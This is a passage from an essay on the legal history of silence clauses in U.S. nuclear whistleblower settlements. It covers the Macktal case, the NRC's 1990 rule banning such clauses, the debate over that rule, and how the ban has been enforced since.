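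In its ruling of 13 April 1999, the Fifth Circuit considered arguments close to those Garde had prepared in 1986 about SAFETEAM and about Macktal's intention to go to the NRC. It rejected the SAFETEAM argument because another of its panels had held in 1993 that complaints to a different plant's SAFETEAM were purely internal, and one panel could not overrule another.

The court disagreed with the Board about the memo, ruling that announcing a complaint to the NRC in writing was protected activity. The old law protected an employee who was "about to commence" a proceeding, and the court said those words would be meaningless if they covered only people who had already contacted an agency. But Macktal also had to show that this activity was the likely reason he lost his job. The court agreed with the Board that Brown & Root could reasonably have read the memo as a resignation, and it dismissed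 his appeal. It did not consider the appeal frivolous and refused the company's request for sanctions against him.

Garde's low opinion of the claim was therefore largely justified. After 13 years Macktal had won no compensation for his dismissal, and he would have been worse off without the $15,000 from the settlement. But her argument about his intention to go to the NRC was legally stronger than Judge Schreter Murray allowed, if Garde reported that conversation accurately.

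In its 1998 decision, the Administrative Review Board awarded Macktal fees for his lawyers' work in defeating paragraph 3. It relied on a 1996 ruling by another appeals court that merely offering a worker a settlement with such restrictions broke Section 210. A judge then set the amount, and both sides appealed. The Board later explained that Brown & Root's brief had gone to the wrong office. Thinking the company had given up its appeal, the Board adopted the judge's award. When the company protested, the Board reconsidered and denied the fees. Macktal challenged the denial in the Fifth Circuit, where Judge Sim Lake described the appeal in 2002 as the last stage of a long dispute.

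### Striking the clause or the whole settlement

Under Dole's approach, a company had little reason to leave out a silence clause. If the Secretary read the agreement and struck the clause, the company still kept the release it wanted. Gibbs & Hill, for example, lost only the clause, which it had already offered to waive. If the Secretary did not see the agreement, or the worker obeyed the clause without knowing it was void, the company got silence as well.

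Rejecting the whole settlement changes the company's incentives, because the company may have to defend the claim even after paying to settle it. Macktal's lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called Reich's order a landmark for this reason. He told Prevention of Corporate Liability (*Labor Secretary Rejects Settlement Requiring Whistleblower to Keep Mum*, 1993) that a whistleblower had never before been allowed to keep the proceeds of a settlement and still go to court. Kohn was promoting his own victory, but he was right that the clause had left Brown & Root worse off.

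That price depends on the strength of the worker's claim. Suppose silence is worth $10,000 to a company, and there is an even chance the Secretary will object to the clause.

| If the Secretary objects | What defending the claim would cost | What the company can expect from including the clause |
|---|---|---|
| The clause alone falls | Nothing, because the release survives | A gain of $5,000 |
| The whole settlement falls, and the claim is strong | $100,000 | A loss of $45,000 |
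| The whole settlement falls, and the claim is weak | $5,000 | A gain of $2,500 |

Gibbs & Hill's position was closer to the second row, because investigators had already found in Polizzi's favour and he had asked for five times the amount he settled for. Brown & Root's was closer to the third, although its real legal bills must have been far higher than $5,000. So the harsher remedy may deter least in a case like Macktal's, where the worker has a weak claim but the company wants to keep him from testifying.

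A worker who is happy with a settlement could also lose it because of a clause the company insisted on. Some workers might prefer to keep the department out of their settlements. In *Wampler v. Pullman-Higgins*, the Secretary rejected a settlement and sent the case back, and the worker then withdrew his complaint just before the hearing. In 1996 the Board asked a department lawyer to look into the withdrawal, apparently because it suspected that the two sides had made another deal and were avoiding review.

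Reich wrote that the Fifth Circuit's view of his authority "leaves me no choice"; he did not choose the harsher remedy because he thought it would deter employers better than striking the clause. The court was protecting the right of both sides to make their own bargain, and it had said they could agree to change the terms. A worker who was content with the money would normally have no reason to refuse, since deleting a silence clause only gives the worker more freedom. The company would then lose only some time. It would face a serious problem only if the worker wanted to get out of the deal, as Macktal did, or saw a chance to ask for more money.

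Companies could also protect themselves in advance by adding a savings provision, a term that keeps the rest of a contract in force if part of it fails. In February 1994 Reich rejected another whole settlement, in *Corder v. Bechtel*, over a clause that stopped the worker from telling government agencies about possible violations. But in May, in *Brown v. Holmes & Narver*, he voided a clause that seemed to forbid voluntary discussion of the case with government agencies and approved the rest of the agreement, which he could do because it contained a savings provision. The provision gave the worker's consent beforehand to the remedy that the Fifth Circuit had said the Secretary could not impose. A company that included one could therefore ask for silence with little risk of losing the release.

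## How the NRC wrote its ban, 1989 to 1990

The Labor Department could act against a silence clause only if the settlement was brought before it. The NRC, which could fine licensees, set out to ban such clauses throughout the industry. It published a proposed rule against restrictive settlement agreements on 18 July 1989, the same day Secretary Dole issued her *Polizzi* ruling. The commissioners approved a much simpler rule in February 1990, and it took effect on 20 April.

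Both versions forbade terms that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from giving the NRC information. They differed mainly in how closely licensees had to supervise their contractors.

### The proposal of July 1989

Under the proposal, a licensee had to "assure" that neither it nor its contractors or subcontractors put a silence clause in any agreement affecting employment. It would have had 60 days to set up procedures to:

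- tell its contractors and subcontractors about the ban
- learn of any Section 210 complaint by a contractor's employee about work done for the licensee
- review contractors' Section 210 settlements before the parties signed them

The NRC based the proposal on Comanche Peak, where a contractor had written the clause, so it was natural to ask licensees to review their contractors' settlements. But a licensee might not have been a neutral reviewer. TU Electric would have had to review Macktal's agreement, whose silence clause protected it along with other companies, and weigh that benefit against the risk of a penalty.

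The NRC also asked the public whether a settlement could limit a worker's appearance before a licensing board, for example by requiring the worker to resist a subpoena, if the worker had other ways to inform the agency. And it asked whether every agreement affecting employment should contain a carve-out, a sentence saying that the agreement did not restrict the employee from giving the NRC safety information.

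### What the comments said about contractors

The NRC counted 43 comments on the proposal. Thirty-six opposed it and seven supported it with changes, but almost all the commenters said they supported its aim.

The 43 opinions were not all independent. At least a dozen companies endorsed the letter from the industry group, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC). Georgia Power and Alabama Power sent almost identical letters signed by the same vice president, and much of Cleveland Electric's letter matches Wisconsin Electric's word for word. But the critics included hospitals and universities with no obvious interest in silencing anyone, and their complaints about paperwork were convincing.

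West Virginia University's hospital had about 500 contractors, about 10 of which did licensed work. Its radiation safety officer, Stephen Slack, told the NRC that the hospital would apparently have to brief the firm that paved its car park. Cleveland Electric asked whether buying a light bulb from General Electric would make it responsible for General Electric's employment agreements. According to NUMARC, one utility had more than 10,500 open contracts for nuclear-related purchases, not counting subcontractors.

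The NRC had estimated that a reactor licensee would need about eight hours a year for the procedures. NUMARC's first letter gave the agency's estimate as 12,844 hours, and the group sent a corrected version the next day. Eight hours was still unrealistic for a company with 10,500 contracts.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a utility, doubted that supervision would work. It wrote that a contractor would not willingly admit wrongdoing to a customer, especially when the NRC would then punish the customer. It also thought the proposal would give contractors more reason to pay workers for their silence. That is plausible, since a contractor that had to report each complaint to its customer might pay a worker not to file one.

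TU Electric wanted the NRC to make each contractor responsible for reporting its own settlements. It suggested extending Part 21, which required officers of nuclear suppliers to report serious defects. Conner & Wetterhahn, a law firm writing for itself and its clients, argued that the NRC had no authority to punish a licensee for a contractor's employment decisions. The NRC answered that a licensee could not avoid responsibility by contracting out licensed work. In a 1985 decision about Three Mile Island, the Commission had said that this responsibility covered contractors' harassment of their own workers.

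### How *Polizzi* made a simpler rule possible

The NRC dropped the procedures for reporting complaints and reviewing settlements in advance, giving *Polizzi* as its main reason. Dole had required judges to read settlements and had taken a strict view of silence clauses, so the agency concluded that the department would examine Section 210 settlements closely and that licensees did not need to do so as well.

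This was a reasonable exchange, because the proposed advance review covered only Section 210 settlements, which went to the Labor Department, and a judge had no stake in keeping the worker quiet. The NRC did give up having a licensee see the agreement before anyone signed it. The department also depended on the parties to hand over their agreements, which Brown & Root had refused to do in Macktal's case.

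The NRC could have written a direct ban without *Polizzi*. Paul Sieck of the Ohmart Corporation in Cincinnati had suggested one in August 1989, with wording that began "No licensee, contractor, or sub contractor of a licensee shall impose". He pointed out that drivers have to stop at a stop sign but do not have to promise in writing that they will. *Polizzi* added some assurance that an official would read many of the agreements after the NRC stopped asking licensees to read them.

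| | Proposal, July 1989 | Final rule, March 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Licensees must assure that they and their contractors do not impose silence clauses | No agreement affecting employment may contain a silence clause |
| Contractors' Section 210 complaints | Licensees must have procedures for learning of them | No such duty |
| Contractors' Section 210 settlements | Licensees must review them in advance | No such duty |
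| What the worker must remain free to do | Voluntarily give anyone within the NRC information about possible violations | Take part in protected activity, including giving the NRC information on possible violations or other matters it regulates |

The change in the last row adopted the definition of protected activity already in the NRC's regulations, which included giving the NRC information about possible violations, asking it to act against an employer, and testifying in its proceedings. The NRC said it did this so that all its employee protection rules would cover the same conduct. The change also brought testimony clearly within the text of the ban, whereas the proposal had dealt with licensing boards mainly in its explanation.

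Licensees kept more of the burden than the table suggests. The NRC would hold them responsible for a contractor's silence clause even if they did not know about it, and it left them to decide how to prevent such clauses. A cautious utility might well decide to read its contractors' settlements anyway. In the published notice's explanation of the rule, the NRC also wrote that licensees must notify contractors of the ban, but the text of the rule does not require this.

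### Whether the NRC needed a rule

Many companies thought the existing rules were enough. Section 210 prohibited retaliation, Part 21 required reports of serious defects, and a poster called Form 3 told workers at licensed sites that they could go to the NRC. Cleveland Electric added that the Labor Department was already voiding silence clauses, and that criminal law covered anyone who corruptly persuaded a witness not to testify.

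The NRC replied that its regulations did not specifically address restrictive settlements, and that the courts had not explicitly decided whether Section 210 prohibited them. Dole had voided Polizzi's clause without specifically finding that it violated Section 210. A rule of its own would let the NRC penalise a licensee over such a clause.

The NRC also pointed out that companies had signed these agreements while all the existing rules were in force, which is a good answer to the claim that the rules were sufficient. A poster is of limited use to a worker who has read it and then signed a contract that seems to contradict it.

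Several companies objected that the NRC had cited only one case, but by the time it issued the final rule, it could cite its survey. The survey also helped the NRC decide how broad the ban should be. NUMARC wanted to limit it to Section 210 settlements, arguing that a wider rule would distract from the main problem and might intrude on the work of other agencies, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But some of the agreements that licensees reported in the survey had settled lawsuits in state and federal courts. The NRC kept the wider ban, since a worker who promises silence to end a state lawsuit may know as much about the plant as one who settles a Section 210 complaint.

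NUMARC moved some way towards the NRC's position before the vote. Senator Breaux wrote to the group in November 1989 to complain about its comments, and it met his staff on 4 December. NUMARC (1989) dropped its objection about the single case and told the NRC in a further letter that it now understood the subcommittee's position on restrictive clauses. It endorsed a type of agreement that Northeast Utilities had described to Breaux and that he had praised in the Senate, but it kept its request for a narrower rule.

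### The word "discourage" and company secrets

Other critics thought the wording was too vague. Conner & Wetterhahn asked whether an agreement would "restrict" or "discourage" reporting if a worker gave up the chance of reinstatement for a lump sum, since that worker would see nothing more at the plant and so have less to report. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company asked the NRC to delete both words, because they might prevent an employer from requiring staff to report faults internally.

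The NRC kept the words without defining them. It said that it preferred workers to go first to their managers, who could act soonest, and that the rule did not stop them from doing so. But workers who felt unable to talk to their managers had to be free to come to the NRC. This suggests that a company could encourage internal reporting but could not require it before a worker contacted the agency. The NRC did not answer the question about reinstatement. Such a settlement would probably be acceptable, because it leaves the worker free to report what he or she already knows.

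Westinghouse argued that the proposal would "strike at the very heart" of agreements that protected proprietary information, and asked for procedures to keep anything a worker disclosed confidential. The NRC replied that its regulations already protected such information. It said an employer should at most require a worker to tell the NRC that something might be proprietary, so that the agency could handle it properly. A company could therefore still use a nondisclosure agreement against a competitor, but not to delay or prevent a report to the NRC.

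### Whether a worker could give up the right to testify

The NRC reported that five commenters answering its first question to the public would allow some restrictions and four would allow none. TU Electric thought limited restrictions were acceptable if other ways of informing the NRC remained "available and protected". NUMARC thought limits on testimony were sometimes appropriate "to maintain a viable adjudicatory process", but did not explain how such limits would help. General Electric wanted to be able to make a settlement conditional on the whistleblower dropping a petition for NRC action.

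Duke Power made a more careful proposal. It accepted that a worker who settled early must be able to take part in the NRC's investigation. But once the worker had raised a concern and the agency had dealt with it, Duke thought a settlement should be able to stop the worker from using the same concern to "multiply litigation vexatiously". That would protect a company from a real nuisance, but somebody would have to decide whether a concern was the same one, and a worker who was unsure might stay silent for fear of being sued.

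Some of the support for a complete ban came from people who disagreed about much else. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy argued that restrictions would deprive parties to a hearing of their rights to subpoena witnesses and present evidence. The Washington Public Power Supply System opposed the proposal, but told the NRC that any rule should be "as black and white as possible" because fine distinctions about testimony would lead to litigation. Garde thought a complete ban would prevent misunderstandings between lawyers and their clients about what they could bargain over.

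The NRC decided to allow no restrictions. It cited *Polizzi* and said that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to write guidance separating good restrictions from bad ones. This was a clear change from the Commission's first view of Macktal's agreement. Cleveland Electric, Wisconsin Electric and Conner & Wetterhahn quoted that view in their comments, even though the Commission had since withdrawn it.

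### Commissioner Roberts and the cost of a ban

Thomas Roberts was the only commissioner to vote against the final rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Affirmation/Discussion and Vote* (1990) records the two-minute public meeting on 15 February. The commissioners had done most of their deciding in writing before then, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Forwards addl documents re legislative history for final rulemaking* (2024), an index, lists three written votes in favour from the preceding four weeks. At the meeting Roberts said only that nobody should take his vote to mean that the Commission ought not to have all relevant safety information.

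He had given his reasons with the proposal. He believed that an agreement was legal if it left a whistleblower free to bring safety information to the Commission, and he saw no safety reason to stop workers from giving up even one of their ways of reaching it. He also thought the proposal would cause unnecessary litigation and interfere in contracts between licensees and their contractors.

Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy answered the point about contracts by writing to the NRC, "Freedom of contract is not absolute." Congress had already limited what nuclear employers could do to their workers through Section 210, and had outlawed employment discrimination by race, sex and age. Roberts's objection was stronger against the supervision of contractors, most of which the NRC removed. His view of the law also became harder to defend on the day the NRC published it, when Dole voided a clause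 in an agreement that left Polizzi free to report.

The question about litigation is harder. In an example with invented figures, a worker will drop a retaliation claim for $30,000, while a trial would cost the employer $50,000 in legal fees and expected losses. The worker's silence about safety is worth another $100,000 to the employer.

The employer will pay up to $150,000 for a release and a silence clause together, but only up to $50,000 for the release alone, which is all it can buy under a ban. The worker will accept $30,000 or more, so even with the ban they can settle for between $30,000 and $50,000 instead of going to trial.

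The ban would cause a trial if the worker wanted $60,000 to settle. The employer would have paid that for a release and silence, but it would rather spend $50,000 on a trial than $60,000 on a release alone.

| The least the worker will accept | Without a ban (employer pays up to $150,000) | With a ban (employer pays up to $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | They settle | They settle |
| $60,000 | They settle | They go to trial |
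| $160,000 | They go to trial | They go to trial |

So Roberts was right that a ban could cause some trials, but in this example it does so only when the worker's lowest price is between $50,000 and $150,000. Suppose both sides expect a trial to produce an average award of $35,000, and the employer would spend $15,000 on lawyers and the worker $5,000. The trial would then cost the employer $50,000 and leave the worker with $30,000, so the worker would be better off financially settling for anything above $30,000. As long as both sides make the same forecast, they have room to settle without a silence clause, because a trial costs both of them money.

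The worker and employer may fail to settle if the worker is much more optimistic than the employer, or wants a public ruling. In those cases a payment for silence can lead them to settle, and the ban rules out that payment. But the settlements lost this way are those in which the employer would have paid for silence as well as for the claim, and the NRC had most reason to prevent those.

The ban can also cost workers money when they do settle. In the first case, the worker could have asked for as much as $150,000 without a ban, but can get no more than $50,000 with one. Workers with weak claims would lose the most. Under the 1990 rule, Macktal, who by Garde's account had little left to sell but his testimony, might have received far less than $35,000. This loss is real, but the extra money would have been payment for withholding evidence rather than compensation for retaliation.

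Garde told the NRC that Roberts's question had no clear answer. She feared that companies would fight every claim for as long as they could, so she wanted stronger enforcement along with the ban. But an ordinary settlement still ends the case without a public trial, so a company that wants to avoid publicity may pay more than its expected trial costs even when it cannot buy silence.

Nobody gave the NRC figures on how many settlements depended on silence. Conner & Wetterhahn, a firm arguing against the rule, wrote that the parties had settled "literally hundreds" of cases filed with the Labor Department, but it gave no source. Licensees had reported 18 restrictive agreements by August 1989, though the survey probably missed some. If the firm's number is roughly right, most employers apparently managed to settle without a silence clause, and the ban probably caused only modest extra litigation.

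### Commissioner Curtiss's doubt

James Curtiss voted for the rule "reluctantly", partly because the Labor Department had by then adopted the position the NRC had urged on it. In comments the NRC published with the rule, he asked why the ban should cover only agreements affecting employment. He argued that if the aim was to keep information flowing to the Commission, it should not matter whether the person who promised silence was an employee. Employees might have better information because of their special access to the plant, but he did not think that justified accepting restrictions on anyone else. He thought the rule's logic led to a ban on such restrictions in every settlement, and that the Commission should recognise it was moving in that direction.

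Two examples in Garde's letter support him. She wrote that Kansas Gas & Electric had obtained a court order preventing a citizens' group and its lawyers from disclosing safety information that dozens of workers had given them. The group was appealing. She also objected that the NRC tolerated complete secrecy in a lawsuit between Houston Lighting and Power and Brown & Root that concerned matters central to safety. A ban on silence clauses in employment agreements would not have covered either dispute, because the first involved a citizens' group and the second was between two companies.

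When an intervenor settles a licensing case, it normally agrees to stop contesting the licence, as CASE did at Comanche Peak. A ban on any restriction in any settlement might have made such agreements impossible, although the NRC did not give this reason for caution in reply to Curtiss. NUMARC had worried that even the original proposal could have this effect.

That problem seems solvable. The NRC could have let a group withdraw from a hearing while forbidding any promise to withhold information from the agency. CASE's own agreement had reserved its right to report safety concerns. Curtiss was right that the NRC's reasoning applied to more people than its rule did.

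### What the NRC left out

On the NRC's second question, about a compulsory carve-out, four commenters were in favour and four against. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy thought the carve-out would leave workers in no doubt about their rights. Garde thought it would prevent unwritten understandings that a worker should keep quiet. The Washington Public Power Supply System wanted it because a company that used the approved wording would have a "safe harbor", meaning that the NRC would treat it as having complied.

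Northeast Utilities objected that a requirement covering all employment agreements would apply to union contracts and pension plans, where nobody would think of restricting safety reports. General Electric called the requirement an unjustified interference with an employer's right to manage its business.

The NRC decided against the carve-out because Polizzi's agreement had contained such a sentence and was still unacceptable, and because workers could already read about their rights on the Form 3 poster. The first reason is a good argument against a safe harbour, since a company could have included the approved sentence and then restricted testimony in the next paragraph. But it is a weak argument against requiring the sentence as well as banning silence clauses. Macktal's agreement had no carve-out, and he believed he could not speak to the NRC. A former employee reading an old settlement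 at home is also unlikely to have a copy of the poster.

The NRC could have met Northeast Utilities' objection by requiring the sentence only in settlements. Instead it said it would consider adding a warning about restrictive settlements to Form 3, as NUMARC had suggested.

Marvin Lewis of Philadelphia had suggested in a letter to Stello on 1 May 1989, before the NRC published its proposal, that companies file all such agreements in the NRC's public records. He thought a licensee was biased when judging whether its own agreement raised a safety issue. Public filing would have let outsiders check the companies' judgement, including in settlements of court cases.

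Filing the settlements would have meant some loss of privacy, since workers might not want future employers to read about their disputes. Companies could have removed names and sums before filing, but the NRC did not discuss this. It said only that it was not convinced filing would significantly improve on a simple ban, which intruded least on relations between employers and workers.

Lewis also wanted workers to remain free to speak to intervenors and anyone else with an interest, and Garde wanted the ban to protect disclosures to the public. Northeast Utilities asked the NRC to state clearly that settlements could restrict what workers told the media, though it accepted that settlements could not stop workers from reporting other kinds of safety problems to other government agencies. The NRC declined to extend the ban beyond communications with itself.

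That decision fitted the purpose of the rule, but it weakened the protection for testimony. Under the final text, a settlement could not stop a former inspector from testifying before a licensing board about bad welds. But the rule did not expressly forbid a term in the same settlement that barred the inspector from speaking to the intervenor challenging those welds. The inspector could argue that such a term would "discourage" testimony, since intervenors often find the witnesses. Relying on that argument would be risky, though, because the NRC had refused to protect conversations with other people.

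## What the ban has covered in practice since 1990

The NRC repeats its ban on silence clauses in several parts of its regulations, for different kinds of licence. The version for nuclear power plants is 10 CFR 50.7(f). The wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) matches eCFR's *Employee protection*, the section for nuclear waste repositories, as of 17 August 2026.

The NRC was revising its regulations in 2025 and 2026, but as of August 2026 it had not amended the repository section since 2014. According to eCFR, the same ban was still in force in July 2026 for companies that apply for reactor licences and design approvals under Part 52. This suggests that the NRC did not mean to drop the ban, although it could change section 50.7 separately.

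### What the words cover

The ban applies to any agreement "affecting the compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". The rule gives a Section 211 settlement as an example, but the ban would also cover a hiring contract, a severance agreement or the settlement of a state lawsuit. The 1990 text had "and privileges", so a company might have argued that an agreement had to affect all four. The NRC changed "and" to "or" in 1993 to match the wording of the law.

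The paragraph on penalties, not paragraph (f) itself, names the companies that must obey the ban. If a licensee, a licence applicant, or one of their contractors or subcontractors breaks it, the NRC can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, impose a fine, or take other enforcement action. Under the version published in NRC (1993), the NRC could fine only the licensee or applicant. The current text adds contractors and subcontractors, so the NRC could now fine a company in Brown & Root's position directly.

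An agreement may not contain a term that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. The word "discourage" presumably covers terms that let a worker report but make reporting expensive. Suppose a company promises a former inspector $2,000 a month for three years, provided the NRC does not investigate welding at the plant. The inspector can still call the NRC, but an early call might cost $72,000. The rule also concerns what a term "would" do, so a company should not be able to defend a term by saying it never meant to enforce it.

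Besides reporting, testifying and asking the NRC to act, protected activity now includes refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem. It also includes helping with any of these, even if no formal proceeding follows.

The rule protects testimony in NRC proceedings, before Congress, and in federal or state proceedings about the two main nuclear safety laws. It may not cover everything in Polizzi's agreement, which also kept him out of state hearings on electricity rates. A rate hearing might not involve those laws, even if its outcome depended on the cost of repairing bad work.

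In 1993, a year after Congress extended Section 211 to cover reports to an employer, the NRC added the words "or to his or her employer" to paragraph (f). A worker who gets a job back in a settlement therefore cannot be made to promise silence towards supervisors. The wording applies less clearly when a contractor's employee wants to warn the utility, since the utility is not the employer. But the list of protected activities is not exhaustive, and the utility would have a hard time explaining to the NRC why it did not want the warning.

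The NRC had also proposed adding that it expected licensees to tell their contractors about the ban on retaliation. Winston & Strawn, a law firm commenting for four utilities, objected that the NRC had not explained what this requirement involved but might punish a licensee for breaking it. The NRC agreed that the wording might be hard to enforce and deleted it, although the agency was still finding contractors that had retaliated against workers.

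### A forbidden clause and an unenforceable one

The rule forbids silence clauses and exposes a company to punishment for using them, but it contains no provision voiding them. If a company sued a former inspector for breaking one, the inspector would have to ask the judge not to enforce it on public policy grounds.

The National Whistleblower Center (1992), an advocacy group, cited *Town of Newton v. Rumery*, a 1987 Supreme Court case, on this point. Under that decision, a court will not enforce a promise if the harm to public policy outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The NRC's rule should help the inspector, who can show the judge a federal regulation forbidding that kind of term. But the argument does not depend on the rule, since Dole voided Polizzi's clause before the rule existed.

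A court can apply public policy to contracts unrelated to employment, which the NRC's rule does not cover. But the NRC can act under its rule before a company sues anyone. That matters to a worker who cannot afford a court case to find out whether a clause is valid.

### The offer to a Millstone worker

A worker at the Millstone plant complained to the NRC about a settlement that Connecticut Light and Power and a contractor, W. J. Barney Corporation, offered him in the first half of 1989. He said it would have restricted him from taking safety concerns to the NRC. He also objected to promising never to seek work with either company again, which he considered blacklisting.

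In a June letter, the NRC official Wenzinger (1990) replied that the agency would take no action. The NRC saw no need to do more about past agreements because the industry had received a clear message that such terms were void, and the agency had since changed its regulations. It took the same view of an agreement that the companies had only proposed, and found nothing in the draft to show that anyone had tried to blacklist him.

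The NRC could not fairly have fined the companies under a rule that took effect a year after the offer. But the draft was evidence of how they wrote settlements, and other workers might have accepted similar terms. Wenzinger's letter did not mention any attempt to find out whether any had. In 1996, Connecticut Light and Power lost the appeals court case in which the judges held that merely offering a restrictive settlement broke Section 210.

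### TU Electric's settlements with the minority owners

Three public bodies and cooperatives owned minority shares of Comanche Peak and had sued TU Electric over the project. TU Electric settled with each of them by buying its share and ending the lawsuit. Orr, Orr and colleagues (1992), in *Supplement to Petition to Intervene and Request for Hearing*, took the following figures from the company's reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. (The petitioners, who opposed the plant's second reactor, included Macktal.)

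| Minority owner | Date of settlement | Approximate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Municipal Power Agency | February 1988 | $456.9 million |
| Brazos Electric Power Cooperative | July 1988 | $297.7 million |
| Tex-La Electric Cooperative | March 1989 | $163 million |

The petitioners called the agreements restrictive. For these sums, TU Electric got part of a nuclear plant and an end to lawsuits that had produced a lot of evidence about the plant, so it was not paying only for silence. In August 1987 Brazos had alleged to the licensing board that TU Electric had made misrepresentations or withheld information on 17 subjects, including the adequacy of construction, the competence of contractors and the accuracy of its statements to the NRC. Brazos was suing TU Electric at the time, and the settlement ended that lawsuit.

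In June 1992 the National Whistleblower Center, chaired by Macktal's lawyer Stephen Kohn, asked the NRC to suspend Comanche Peak Unit 1's operating licence and Unit 2's construction permit because of the Tex-La agreement. Tex-La had promised that neither it nor anyone acting for it would oppose the plant before any court or agency. It had also promised to do whatever was "necessary or appropriate" to stop its consultants and lawyers from helping TU Electric's opponents before the NRC. When an opponent of the plant asked for help in 1992, Tex-La's lawyer replied that its employees, lawyers and consultants could not cooperate with any third party opposing the licence.

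TU Electric answered in *Response to Kohn 2.206 Petition Regarding Tex-La* (1992), a letter signed by Roger Walker, its manager of regulatory affairs. The company said the agreement was a sales contract that settled a business dispute between two utilities, so section 50.7(f) did not apply. It also said a Tex-La employee who was not acting for Tex-La could still inform the NRC or testify. The NRC had received the agreement in May 1989, and in 1990 it had declined to ban restrictions on talking to third parties. The company argued that nobody could settle a lawsuit without promising not to sue again, and pointed out that CASE had made the same promise.

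The National Whistleblower Center replied that, besides promising not to sue, Tex-La had promised not to help anyone else oppose the plant. Tex-La's lawyers needed its permission to disclose what they had learned, and Tex-La had promised never to give it. The group also cited *Nunn v. Duke Power*, a 1987 Labor Department decision that protected a worker's contacts with a citizens' group intervening in a licensing case. If helping an intervenor was protected activity, the NRC's refusal to protect conversations with third parties in general did not settle the matter.

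TU Electric had the better argument about whether the rule applied. It is hard to call the sale of part of a power plant an agreement affecting employment, and Commissioner Curtiss had asked in 1990 why the ban should be limited to such agreements. The group could have argued that Tex-La would have to order its staff not to help the plant's opponents, making silence a condition of their jobs. But the group mainly asserted in its letter that section 50.7(f) covered employees, lawyers and paid consultants.

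The group had a stronger case about the agreement's effects. TU Electric's distinction between speaking for Tex-La and speaking for oneself would be hard for an engineer to apply, especially one whose knowledge of the plant all came from working on Tex-La's lawsuit.

In September 1992 the NRC asked for the agreements with all the former minority owners. TU Electric supplied them six days later, with its *Response to Request for Documents to Support NRC Staff Review* (1992). The staff wrote to TU Electric on 12 January 1993. According to the NRC's *Order* (1993), the staff had reached a conclusion "similar" to the petitioners' allegation that the agreements were restrictive. The order does not say whether the staff thought the agreements broke section 50.7(f).

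The staff also required Brazos to state under oath what it was doing to ensure that nobody felt barred from bringing safety concerns to the agency. TU Electric told Brazos on 3 February that the terms were "not intended to prohibit" such communication and that it would not enforce them that way. A week later Brazos told the NRC that it had never read the agreement as a ban on giving the agency safety information. It had sent its lawyers copies of the letters from the NRC and TU Electric, but it did not mention sending them to the experts it had employed on the case. Those experts, whom Brazos had told in July 1988 to stop work immediately, were probably among the people who knew most about the plant.

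In *Petitioners' Motion to Stay Issuance of Full Power License*, Orr and Orr (1993) asked the Commission on 15 March to delay Unit 2's licence, partly because the minority owners' evidence was still secret. In response, the Commission asked its staff on 26 March whether the replies gave "reasonable assurance" that the former owners' employees and contractors knew they could come to the NRC. Four days later the NRC dismissed the separate challenge to Unit 2's construction permit as moot, because the reactor was substantially complete, and left the request for a delay to a later order. The NRC's *Facility Operating License* (1993) for Unit 2 is dated 6 April, so the dispute delayed the reactor little, if at all.

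The group got TU Electric to give up any claim that the agreements barred reports to the NRC, even though section 50.7(f) probably did not cover the agreements. An expert could now call the NRC without fear of TU Electric. But the waiver did not help intervenors who wanted to use the minority owners' evidence, because Tex-La's promise not to help the plant's opponents still applied.

### Correcting agreements instead of fining companies

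Eight years after the ban, companies were still writing clauses that broke it. NRC (1998), Information Notice 98-33, reminded all licence holders of the rule on 28 August 1998. The notice explained that the Labor Department had required several licensees and contractors to amend settlements that would have restricted or discouraged protected activity. (Texas A&M University's library catalogue lists the NRC notice as 98-32, but the NRC's *Information Notice No. 98-32* (1999) explains that the agency decided not to use that number.)

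In the notice, the NRC also treated restrictive agreements as violations when companies had only offered them to employees. This was a tougher position than it had taken with the Millstone worker, although it now had a rule to apply. The notice added no requirements, and companies did not have to reply.

It also described how licensees had complied by including a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement restricts the employee's ability to engage in protected activities. In 1990 the NRC had refused to require a carve-out, partly because Polizzi's agreement contained one and was still unacceptable. The two positions can be reconciled because Polizzi's carve-out did not cover voluntary testimony, which a carve-out for all protected activity would. A worker would still have to know what "protected activities" means, so the sentence would be more useful if it mentioned calling the NRC and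 testifying.

The NRC later began reading some settlements itself. Under a policy it published in August 2004, a worker and a company can try mediation before the agency investigates a retaliation complaint. *Potential Pitfalls to Avoid* (Ghasemian, 2010), a presentation by the official who managed the programme, describes what happens if they settle. One of the parties sends the agreement to the NRC, whose lawyers usually take ten business days to review it. If they find a restrictive term, an official asks one of the parties to fix it. Once the agreement is acceptable, the NRC closes the retaliation case without investigating.

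Ghasemian's form letters to both sides say that the NRC has found no restrictive provisions and will take no enforcement action over the alleged retaliation. The worker's letter adds that the settlement does not affect any technical concerns, which the NRC handles separately. The NRC applies the same review to settlements from similar mediation programmes run by licensees.

Companies want the letter closing the case, which gives them a good reason to remove a silence clause. But a company that includes one anyway may be delayed by only a few weeks. Ghasemian also warned that one party might have no incentive to cooperate with changes, and suggested making the parties' duty to carry out the agreement depend on the NRC's review. A company that had not yet paid would then have to wait for approval, and so would a worker who needed the money.

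Ghasemian told lawyers not to assume that Labor Department approval could replace the NRC's review. When the NRC simplified its rule in 1990, it had counted on the department's review. By 2010 the NRC evidently thought a second review was worthwhile, at least for cases it might otherwise investigate.

The NRC took no action in the Millstone case and obtained a waiver in the minority owners' case. The 1998 notice describes amended settlements, and the mediation programme also corrects the wording of agreements. None of these accounts mentions a fine for a silence clause. The lack of fines is consistent with an agency that prefers correction, but it is weak evidence of how often companies still use such clauses. When the NRC gets a clause removed during mediation, the final letter states only that the agreement contains no restrictive provisions. The number of fines is also a poor guide to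 agreements that nobody sends in, such as a severance contract with someone who never complained of retaliation.

### Five clauses an inspector might be asked to sign

Suppose an inspector who questioned some welds is settling a retaliation complaint, and the company proposes five further terms. The rule does not name any of them, so whether it prohibits each one depends on its wording and on what the NRC and the Labor Department have said about similar terms.

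A promise to keep the settlement amount secret should be acceptable, because an inspector can describe every bad weld without mentioning the money. But the promise needs an exception for the agencies that review the settlement, and it should not cover all the other terms. Macktal risked having to repay everything if he showed the NRC the clause that worried him, and a threat like that would almost certainly "discourage" a worker from asking for help.

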